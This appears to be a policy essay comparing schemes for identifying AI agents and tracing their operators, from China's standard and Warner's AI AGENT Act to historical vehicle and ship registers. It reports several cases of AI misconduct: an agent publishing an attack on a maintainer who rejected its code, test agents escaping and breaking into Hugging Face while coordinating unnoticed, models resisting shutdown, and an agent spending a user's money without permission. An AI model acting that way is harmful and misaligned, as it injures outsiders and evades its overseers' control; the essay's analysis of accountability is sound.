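On 26 June, China's State Administration for Market Regulation released a national standard called "Artificial Intelligence Agent Interconnection". Cao (2026) bases her account in *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard* on a report by the state broadcaster CCTV. The standard is meant to give all AI agents a single framework for managing identity. Its seven parts range from the overall architecture to how agents use tools, and one covers the creation of identity codes.

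China's standard mainly addresses the difficulty of getting agents built by different companies to work together safely. When a manufacturer's purchasing agent places an order with a supplier's sales agent, each must be able to identify the other and exchange messages with it. If every company uses its own method, somebody has to build a new connection for each pair. CCTV said that standard components would cut development costs and bring products to market sooner. Estonia's bill is meant to show who is responsible for an agent, while China's standard is at least as much about helping businesses use agents.

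The identity code belongs to the agent. Cao's report does not say who issues it, whether it can be traced to a named person or company, or whether anyone must use it. Chinese law already requires many online services to check their users' real names, so a company that runs an agent for a customer will often know who the customer is. But a supplier that received only the agent's code would still need a way to get the customer's name from that company.

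China's national standards are either mandatory, mainly for matters such as health, safety and security, or recommended. A standard for connecting software would normally be recommended, but it might not stay optional for long, because a regulator can cite it in a binding rule and state-owned companies can require it in their contracts. Either way, an agent without a code would probably still run but have trouble connecting to systems that followed the standard.

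### A US bill offers agents access in return for registration

Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, released a draft of the AI AGENT Act on 29 June. Its official purpose is to promote competition and make it easier for consumers to switch between online services. PYMNTS's *Sen. Mark Warner Plans Bill to Regulate AI Agents* (2026) reports that some technology companies have objected to outside agents because fewer human visitors could mean less advertising revenue. Amazon changed its code to keep out competing agents, though its chief executive has said he is open to admitting them. Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* suggests that independent agents could be a "counterweight" to the platforms, for example by finding users better deals.

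The draft *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) covers platforms that had more than 50 million American customers or subscribers in any month of the past year, including those for shopping, social media, personal finance and AI. These platforms would have to let users appoint an agent to shop, post and manage settings for them on the same terms as the users themselves. In return, the agent's provider would first have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, in a bargain similar to the one New York's motorists made in 1901.

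Companies would have to register as providers, and so would people who run a self-hosted agent only for themselves. Registering might not take much work, since the FTC could let providers do it by making a statement about themselves. The FTC or an approved certification body would then have 180 days to evaluate the registration. The draft does not expressly require the agent to wait for the result, so a provider who lied could apparently have access for up to six months before anyone checked. The Federal Aviation Administration had a similar weakness when it accepted aircraft owners' own statements.

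The FTC could not approve a certification body that belonged to a single provider or platform, or got most of its income from one. A body paid by 20 providers would pass this test but still depend on the firms it certified. TrustARC had many paying customers, and the websites it certified turned out to be less trustworthy than uncertified ones.

### What providers would owe their users

Warner's office explains in the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* (2026) that registration is meant to keep out malicious apps that pose as helpful tools. It gives the example of "This Is Your Digital Life", a quiz app that collected Facebook users' data for the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. Facebook knew who had built that app, so a register alone would have added little. The draft's rules on conduct would have mattered more:

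- An agent may not benefit itself at the user's expense or go against the user's instructions or reasonable expectations.
- It may not use or keep the user's data for advertising, profiling or sale.
- It may not pass its authority to another company's agent without the user's specific permission, and the second agent then has the same duties.
- It must keep a record of its actions as it takes them and show it to the user on request.

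No contract or terms of service could waive these duties. The rule on passing authority to others would apply to chains of agents from different companies, like the one Arbel and colleagues imagined, but not to copies run by the same company.

The record is for the user, who can also tell the agent to delete it. That protects privacy, but the record would be a poor source of evidence for anyone the agent harmed. A user who sent an agent to defraud sellers on a marketplace could have the record erased, and the sellers would have to rely on the platform's own logs.

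### Who checks, and what happens without registration

The bill would let the large platforms turn away an agent whose provider had not registered, one that repeatedly helped with fraud, or one whose user had withdrawn permission. They could also refuse an agent on security grounds, but would have to report the refusal to the FTC and give the provider time to fix the problem (the draft suggests 14 days). The provider could appeal.

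The draft permits platforms to refuse unregistered agents but does not require them to. According to CyberScoop's *Warner bill would create federally vetted list for secure, trustworthy AI agents*, the FTC could remove a provider from its list but could not stop a platform from dealing with it. But a provider that used the platform's interface without registering would break the law, and the FTC would count each affected user as a separate violation when it set a fine.

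CyberScoop also reports that providers would have to link each agent to its human operator's identity. The draft itself is less specific. It would require the FTC to write rules that make an agent's request for access "a verifiable request", but it does not give each agent a number. The platform would often know the user anyway, since the agent would be using that person's account.

An agent can avoid the check by using the platform as a person would. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the bill envisages a separate interface for agents and does not deal with agents that control the user's own browser. A platform might not notice an agent that used the interface meant for people. Most honest providers would presumably prefer the official agent interface, because the platform would have to keep it working and could not favour its own agent, but a fraudster would not care about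 either advantage.

The draft bill also doesn't specify who pays when an agent makes a mistake. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive room than expected. The loss could fall on the hotel, the platform, the provider or the user. The bill calls for the FTC to set up a working group of federal agencies to propose ways to protect businesses and the government from agents' fraud, misuse and mistakes.

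### Federal standards and the bill's prospects

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards for the US government and industry, would have 180 days after the bill became law to choose or write the technical methods. These would cover limited permissions that a user can cancel, verification of an agent's identity and registration, immediate notice of a cancellation, and auditable records. Davis Wright Tremaine expects that NIST could draw on the work of the Internet Engineering Task Force. The 180-day deadline looks optimistic because the group's draft for signing web requests is already behind schedule and has no way to revoke a stolen key immediately.

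Warner introduced the bill on 21 July as S. 5051, and the Senate referred it to its commerce committee (U.S. Senate, *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, 2026). He had no co-sponsors at that point. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse, and a senator would have to reintroduce it.

OpenAI disclosed on the same July day that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and Warner cited the attack when he presented his bills. But those agents had escaped from a test and weren't using a platform on a customer's behalf, so a register of consumer agents would have done little to stop them. Another bill in the package, the Secure AI Development Act, is more relevant. It would require developers to test the most advanced models in a secure environment before release, and would set up voluntary incident reporting modelled on aviation's, according to the Office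 of Senator Mark Warner's *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026).

### Registers of agents and registers of AI products

| | Estonia's bill | China's standard | Warner's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it identifies | One agent per person, through a code linked to that person | An agent | The agent's provider |
| Main harm it addresses | Services cannot tell people from their agents | Agents from different companies cannot connect easily and safely | Platforms exclude rival agents, and providers may misuse users' data |
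| Who runs it | The state | A state regulator published it; the issuer of codes is unclear | The FTC |
| Is it compulsory? | No | Unclear, probably not by itself | Yes, for agents that use a large platform's special interface |
| Who checks | Online services | Presumably the systems that agents connect to | Large platforms |
| An agent without registration | Can still work through its owner's login | May be unable to connect | Platforms may refuse it, and its provider risks a fine |

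Other laws register AI companies or their products, which is more like approving a car model before it goes on sale than issuing a number plate. Under the European Union's AI Act, the maker of a high-risk system, such as software that ranks job applicants, will generally have to enter itself and the system in an EU database before selling it. One entry covers every copy, so a regulator can use it to find the maker and ask about testing, but a shop can't use it to find out whose agent ordered 50 laptops and never paid. China has also required companies since 2022 to file details of certain recommendation algorithms with its internet regulator, separately from the June standard.

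Warner's bill shares features with both types. Its register would list firms, as a register of developers does, but a platform would check it when a particular agent asked for access, and the agent would also need a particular user's permission. A company that builds an AI model and also offers a shopping agent could have to comply with both kinds of law.

CPO Magazine reports that Argentina is drafting laws to register businesses made up of AI agents as "non-human corporations", without requiring a unique ID for each agent. A supplier might then know which company owed it money but not which of the company's agents had placed the order. Estonia would instead start with individual people and leave companies out for now.

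## Which lessons carry over to AI agents and which do not

Proposals for identifying AI agents differ on what to identify. Estonia's bill would give each person's agent a code, Warner's would list the firms that provide agents, and Chan and colleagues would number every session separately. Cars did not require this choice, because a car leaves the factory as one object and remains one until somebody scraps it. This difference affects all five parts of an enforceable identifier, but it has the least effect on the link to someone who can pay, which is the part that matters most to an injured person.

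### Which thing gets the number

Giving an agent a unique number is as easy as giving one to a car, but deciding what to number is harder. Arbel and colleagues describe several cases where the answer is unclear. The assistant in their story about the householder's internet connection could count as one agent or, with its seventeen copies, as eighteen. An agent may get new model weights, instructions and memories one after another until nothing of the original is left. If somebody copies an agent halfway through a job, each copy could equally be called the original. Examining the software does not resolve these cases, because researchers cannot reliably read a model's goals from its weights.

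The shipping Acts of the 1780s avoided such puzzles by listing the changes that required a new certificate. Chan and colleagues' rules for reopened and branching chats serve the same purpose.

The exact number of agents matters little for tracing a person. If every copy leads to the same householder, an injured neighbour can contact that person whether a court counts one agent or eighteen. The law could require a principal with many agents to record which instance did what, as a firm with a fleet of vans logs its drivers. Hadfield and colleagues also want an agent's ID to track which agents it came from. But Chan and colleagues point out that a user can feed the answers of two companies' agents into the user's own program, and neither company can see that the combined agent exists.

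Arbel and colleagues also want the law to act on agents themselves, because agents take many decisions that no human reviews. They compare a legal system that could reach only the principal with one that could hold Walmart liable for an employee's murders but could not punish the employee. To punish an agent, a court has to know where one agent ends and the next begins, which they call "thick" identity. In their example, Anna and Betty are twins and Anna always gets the blame, so punishing Anna does nothing to restrain Betty. Cancelling one ID may also be a very light punishment if the model has a thousand other copies running. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research, in which models that already resisted being shut down did so more often when researchers told them that the computer held their only copy.

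Vehicle registers offer little guidance on deterring AI agents themselves, since a car has no aims of its own. English customs officers could seize a smuggler's ship, but that punished the owner. Arbel and colleagues propose an "algorithmic corporation", which people own and AI agents run. A court could then take the money the agents need for their work, which might deter them. No register of ships or cars has tested anything like this, and finding an agent's human principal doesn't depend on it.

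### No body to stamp

A steel ship's permanent number is marked in its metal, but an AI agent has no physical body to mark. Several designs use a digital signature instead, which is harder to forge than a ship's radio identity but easier to steal. Someone who copies an agent's files may also copy the secret key, and the owner won't notice because the original is still there.

When criminals clone a number plate in London, the fine goes to the innocent keeper of the real plate. Chan and colleagues expect the same problem with agents. An attacker could send spam under another person's ID, and that person may lack the money or expertise to show that the system had failed. They advise investigators not to treat an ID as conclusive evidence.

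Drake's proposed register guards against theft by tying each identity to a security chip. According to IETF's *Agent Identity Registry* (2026), nobody can extract or copy the key that the manufacturer burns into the chip, so a thief would have to steal the device. However, the key identifies the chip, and the chip's owner can use it with any agent, just as a drone pilot can move a broadcast module from one drone to another. The key is enough to find the owner, but it doesn't show an auditor that the agent running today is the one that passed last month's test.

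The best protection cars acquired was a second number to check against the plate, and this lesson carries over to agents almost unchanged. Services that deal with agents often have something to compare with the agent's credential, such as the name on a payment card. If the credential belongs to Mary Jones and the card belongs to somebody else, a hotel should ask questions before it takes the booking. If the identifier is pseudonymous, the hotel could check with the register whether the two names match without learning Jones's name.

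Agents may also exist very briefly. Arbel and colleagues expect a check against an online register to take 100 to 300 milliseconds, so the 20-millisecond agent that Hadfield and colleagues want to cover would be gone before the check finished. In practice the register would have to issue the credential to a longer-lived parent agent, which would vouch for the short-lived agents it starts. A service can also avoid the wait by keeping its own copy of the register's public key, but it will then be slow to learn that the register has cancelled a credential.

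Aircraft carry a fireproof plate so that investigators can identify a burnt wreck. A deleted AI agent leaves nothing similar to examine, so the service it dealt with, or the register, has to keep the record. The agent's own copy is not enough, because under a rule like Warner's the user could have it erased.

### An entry that leads to someone who can pay

The strongest historical lesson for AI agents is to tie registration to insurance or some other security. From 1927, car owners in Massachusetts needed one or the other to get a plate, so the plate number could be used to find a source of compensation as well as the owner. The scheme regulated owners and insurers, so it would have worked equally well for software.

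*Law at the Speed of AI* would register every AI system as a legal object tied to at least one identified person or company. Digital contracts would set out what the agent may do, software would check the agent's actions against those contracts as it worked, and the responsible party could cancel its authority. The proposal addresses a gap in existing technical standards, which can show that an agent exists and has permission to use a system but not who is legally responsible for it. The paper also warns that strict liability, under which a deployer pays even if it was not careless, could discourage people from using agents if they could not manage or insure against the risk.

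Werbach (2026), in *Agents, Inc*, proposes a register with three levels:

- Basic registration gives an agent a unique identifier, so that the legal system can see it.
- Standard registration gives it a defined legal status, and its backers get legal protections in return for taking part.
- Full registration requires a surety bond, which is money pledged against future claims, and a contract that sets out how to resolve disputes.

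Werbach expects insurers to use the register's information, which would lead more people to register their agents without a government mandate. The history is mixed. Lloyd's Register was voluntary, and shipowners cared about it because they wanted insurance. But most American motorists went without insurance until the law required it. People who run agents at home for fun are probably more like those motorists than the shipowners, so insurance may not lead them to register.

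Registers of AI agents could also fail as the American aircraft register did, where some names were false or belonged to shell companies. A reader commenting on Hadfield and colleagues' article at AI Frontiers fears that people would use algorithmic corporations as disposable fronts. The corporations that Arbel and colleagues propose would have to disclose their human owners, but that would help only if somebody checked the names, and the United States has just dropped a similar reporting duty for ordinary companies. Estonia is better placed because the state has already verified each citizen's digital identity. Warner's bill would at first accept providers' own statements about themselves.

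### Who can read it

A license plate has to be legible to a frightened pedestrian. This requirement doesn't carry over to agents' IDs, because computers read them without error. But the person an agent harms may never see its ID, since somebody who gets a scam call from an agent hears only a voice. In Chan and colleagues' example, the telephone company stores the ID with the record of the call, so the victim can report the call without knowing that the ID exists. An ID scheme for agents therefore has to require services to keep the ID and pass it on, which car registration never had to do.

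The victim or the police must be able to look up an identifier to find the owner. For years, American police could pick up drones' serial numbers but had no quick way to find the owners. This mistake is no less likely with AI agents.

### Banks, clouds and platforms as ports

Customs officers could enforce registration because a merchant ship had to call at a port. An agent needs computing power from somewhere, and an agent that does business usually needs a payment method or an account on a website. Each of these could serve as a checkpoint:

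| Possible checkpoint | What it can already check | How an agent could avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Banks and card networks | The customer's legal identity | Cryptocurrency, or the principal's own login |
| Cloud providers | Usually a payment method | A home computer, or a provider that asks no questions |
| Companies that sell access to AI models | An account and a payment method | An open model on the user's own computer |
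| Large platforms | An email address, sometimes a verified identity | The pages meant for human visitors |

Banks are the closest equivalent to ports. When a customer pays by card, as Arbel and colleagues point out, the shop learns that the card is valid, but the bank doesn't disclose who holds it unless a legal process forces it to, so shops already accept a pseudonymous identifier. PayPal, Google and Amazon have all launched protocols for purchases by agents, according to *AI Agents are Rewriting the Web’s Rules of Engagement* (Srinivasan, 2026). In a 2025 survey by the consultancy BCG, cited by Hadfield and colleagues, 42% of consumers said they would let AI do all their shopping in at least one category of product. Requiring agents to have registered IDs when they pay would cover a great deal of ordinary commerce.

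Agents can get round limits on ordinary payments by using cryptocurrency, which has no identity checks and no way to reverse a payment. Hadfield and colleagues warn that strict limits could push agents towards it, much as Western sanctions pushed tankers towards Russian insurers. They suggest that AI companies train models to refuse cryptocurrency unless a human approves. This resembles the duty on drone manufacturers and has the same weakness, because a user can retrain an open model to drop the refusal.

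Computing power is harder to police. Arbel and colleagues argue that a stolen model is harmless until somebody runs it, and they expect sellers of computing power to prefer registered customers, who can be sued. But many open models can run on a home computer, and *Law at the Speed of AI* cites research that Anthropic published in October 2026 suggesting that AI models may be able to copy themselves without access to a data centre. Checks at cloud providers would miss agents running outside data centres.

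Self-hosted agents also have no manufacturer that a regulator could order to build in an identifier. The nearest substitute is the developer of the software that runs them, who could build in the free ID service that Chan and colleagues suggest. Careless users would then get an ID automatically, as buyers of ready-made drones do, but a determined user could delete the code.

Large platforms have their own reasons to ask who is behind an account. In their 2025 paper on shared systems for agents, Chan and colleagues mentioned a fraudster who took millions of dollars from Spotify by generating music and creating fake accounts to play it. They also suggested separate channels for agents, with looser limits on requests, to give agents a reason to identify themselves. They warned that this incentive might not last because agents would soon be able to use ordinary web pages, a weakness that Warner's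 bill shares.

Arbel and colleagues doubt that businesses will check IDs unless the law makes them. Some buyers and sellers want secrecy, and others would rather not know, since checking costs money and may lose them customers. Some victims also have no chance to check an ID, such as a pedestrian hit by a self-driving car, who never chose to deal with it. Arbel and colleagues would therefore require agents that take significant actions to register, and businesses to verify the registration. A business that didn't verify it would share liability.

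The proposal for algorithmic corporations would also deny legal effect to anything done in such a corporation's name without its digital certificate. The shipping Acts of the 1780s likewise denied legal effect to bills of sale that left out the ship's certificate, so buyers did some of the government's checking. This rule would suit agents that make contracts, but it would do nothing about an agent that only publishes things.

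### The agent that attacked a maintainer

Scott Shambaugh's case in February 2026 is a useful test because the agent was self-hosted, its operator was anonymous, and it was not after money. According to Willison, the agent's GitHub account, crabby-rathbun, had picked a task labelled "Good first issue". But the project requires a human who can show that they understand any new code, as Shambaugh explains in a passage quoted in Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece* (2026). He therefore turned the change down, and the agent attacked him.

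On The Shamblog, Shambaugh used GitHub's activity data to show that the agent had worked for 59 hours without a break and published the attack eight hours in. He asked whoever ran it to come forward, anonymously if they liked, and to prove their role by sending him a unique key and then posting the same key from one of the agent's accounts. He had improvised a binding between the agent and its operator, since only someone who controlled the agent could pass the test.

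The operator later posted on the agent's own blog, which showed that they controlled it but did not reveal their name. According to the post, reproduced on The Shamblog, the operator had told the agent to answer comments by itself and had not read the attack before it appeared. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open source developer* reports that the operator apologized if the experiment had harmed Shambaugh. Shambaugh puts the odds at 75% that the agent acted without instructions, 20% that the operator directed it, and 5% that a human was posing as an AI.

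Suppose the operator had taken part in one of the ID schemes:

| Design or scheme | What Shambaugh could have done |
|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | Very little, because no deployer ran the agent, unless a service for self-hosted agents had issued the ID |
| South and colleagues | Asked GitHub who had signed the agent's permission |
| Hadfield and colleagues | Asked the register for the operator's name, with a legal process if it refused |
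| Meunier and Major | Asked GitHub to block everything signed from the operator's web address, without learning who ran it |
| Drake | Recognised the agent's key if it returned under another name, without learning who ran it |
| Hood | Looked up the operator's legal identity, as everyone else could |
| Werbach, full registration | Claimed against the bond, if he won his case |
| Estonia's bill | Traced an Estonian operator, if GitHub read Estonian codes |
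| China's standard | Learned the agent's code, which may or may not lead to a person |
| Warner's bill | Looked for the operator on the trade regulator's list, if GitHub is large enough for the bill to cover |

With Hood's register, Shambaugh would have learned the operator's name soonest, but so would everyone else following the story. He had found clues to the operator's location and kept them to himself because he did not want a witch hunt. A closed register that releases a name only for a good reason, as American vehicle registers now do, would have suited him better.

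The permissions South and colleagues describe would probably not have prevented the attack, because this operator wanted the agent to blog and so would have authorised it to. If the operator had authorised the agent only to submit code, GitHub could have refused the blog post.

None of the numbers would show whether the operator ordered the attack. The keeper of a British car must name the driver, and a similar duty would make the operator hand over the agent's instructions and logs. In this case, the operator volunteered a file of instructions, and Shambaugh noted that it might have been made up.

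The agent did not need an ID to do what it did. Its code, comments and blog all went through GitHub, so GitHub was the natural place to check for one. GitHub's terms allow machine accounts if a person accepts responsibility for them and gives a valid email address, but the address need not reveal who the person is. GitHub could require a registered ID before a machine account posts on strangers' projects. But an operator who wanted to hide could pass the agent off as a human or publish the attack on another site.

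A second incident within days shows the value of a known name. The technology news site Ars Technica published quotations attributed to Shambaugh that its reporter's AI tool had invented. The site admitted it, the reporter apologised, and more than 1,300 people commented on the site's statement. The agent's operator, who had no name to protect, came forward only days later and remained anonymous.

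### Tracing the Hugging Face break-in

Tracing the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face to OpenAI, which had been testing its agents' hacking skills, did not require agent IDs. ai-monitor's *Gesetzliche Kennzeichnungspflicht für KI-Agenten* (2026), a German blog post calling for compulsory IDs, describes more than 70,000 messages that the agents left on improvised message boards. It says their activity went unnoticed for weeks, until Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion.

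A large company with records and a street address is easy to find. When California sued OpenAI on 16 November, it was clear who owned the agents, and according to *Law at the Speed of AI* the case is about whether the company's safeguards were adequate.

An ID requirement would probably not have kept the agents out. They stole login credentials, and a stolen credential looks valid, just as a scrapped tanker's number did to port inspectors. IDs might have helped Hugging Face connect separate intrusions sooner, much as Chan and colleagues expect them to save time in scam investigations. ai-monitor also proposes that AI companies warn affected outsiders within 24 hours of discovering such an incident. That would help a company in Hugging Face's position more than agent IDs would, but only once the AI company had noticed the incident.

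### Surveillance and lockout

An agent may book its user's medical appointments, search for a new job and read about politics. If it shows an ID each time, somebody could assemble a detailed record of the user's life. Chan and colleagues warn in their 2025 paper that a loss of anonymity could expose people to harassment, deter whistleblowers and discourage unusual ideas. In their earlier paper on IDs, they also warned that companies might rank people by their agents' records and unfairly refuse service to some of them, and that an overreaching government could force deployers to reveal their users.

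The usual reply is to use pairwise identifiers and leave the names with a neutral third party. These measures would protect against shops and strangers, but much less against a government that controls the courts or the register. The American experience is discouraging too. Congress closed the states' vehicle records only in 1994, 93 years after New York began registering cars, and by then police were acquiring cameras that could track a car by its plate alone. Computers can read agents' IDs from the first day, so rules on who may search the records and how long anyone may keep them have to be in place when the register opens.

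Registering only the agents of businesses would spare private users, but it would also exempt agents like the one that attacked Shambaugh.

Chan and colleagues share a related worry, that independent users would be shut out. Hadfield and colleagues add that people with no agent may have to prove they are human. Free, automatic IDs would partly address this, as would exemptions. American rules exempt hobbyists' lightest drones because a lighter drone does less damage when it falls. An agent's size doesn't similarly indicate how much harm it could do, so an exemption should depend on what the agent does. Chan and colleagues' focus on large payments and contact with people would exempt a home-made research assistant.

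### Harmful agents will not register

ai-monitor concedes that malicious operators would simply ignore compulsory labels. The reader at AI Frontiers who worried about disposable fronts argues that a hijacked agent, or a copy that nobody has audited, could also slip past the register. That reader would build the checks into computer chips, which would block an unapproved payment before it happened. People can lend IDs as well, though Chan and colleagues think that the risk to an ID's reputation may put them off. Somebody could also use an ID to buy something and then hand it over to a person without one. The paper compares this to buying alcohol for a minor and considers it hard to prevent.

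All of this is true of determined criminals, but few hit-and-run drivers set out intending to crash. They can be traced by their number plates because they had no reason to remove them beforehand. Many operators of harmful agents will be in the same position, careless at first and frightened afterwards. The agent that attacked Shambaugh seems to have had an operator of this kind, if the operator's account is true.

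A missing ID will help expose criminals only when most honest agents carry one. Drones and web requests have not reached that point. For the next few years, an ID requirement is likely to work best at services built only for agents and at banks, where refusing an unidentified customer is already normal.

### Would liability rules be enough?

Some critics would rather improve the law of responsibility than assign numbers to agents. Hyperdimensional's *A Legal Framework for AI Agents* argues that nobody could design a legal framework for agents from scratch. It recommends adapting the existing law of agency case by case, with a new kind of court or arbitration body to settle disputes. A reader at AI Frontiers points to the European Union's AI Act, which treats anyone who puts their own name on a high-risk system, or substantially modifies it, as its legal provider. This makes them accountable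 without a register. The reader admits, however, that the rule covers only high-risk systems and does not help agents identify one another.

*The Stick, the Carrot and the Net* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025) sorts policy options for AI agents by how they treat liability. MLex (*Report compares approaches for US AI agent policy*, 2025) summarises the options as lawsuits for harm, immunity for firms that adopt safeguards, and compensation for victims without proof of fault.

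Liability rules may well be enough where the parties already know each other. Americans for Responsible Innovation give the example of OpenAI's agent Operator, which reportedly spent a user's money without permission. The user knew whose product it was. Chan and colleagues (2025) make a similar point about agents that log in through a bank customer's account, since the bank can already attribute the agents' actions to the customer. But some accounts lead only to a pseudonym, as in Shambaugh's case, where a better liability rule would not have given him anyone to sue. Agents that deal directly with one another have no comparable login.

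Of the three options, only compensation without fault could pay a victim who never learns who was responsible. British motor insurers jointly fund payments to people injured by uninsured or untraced drivers. They can afford it because the law makes every driver buy insurance. A similar fund for victims of unidentified agents would need a list of people to charge, which a register of agents' principals could supply.
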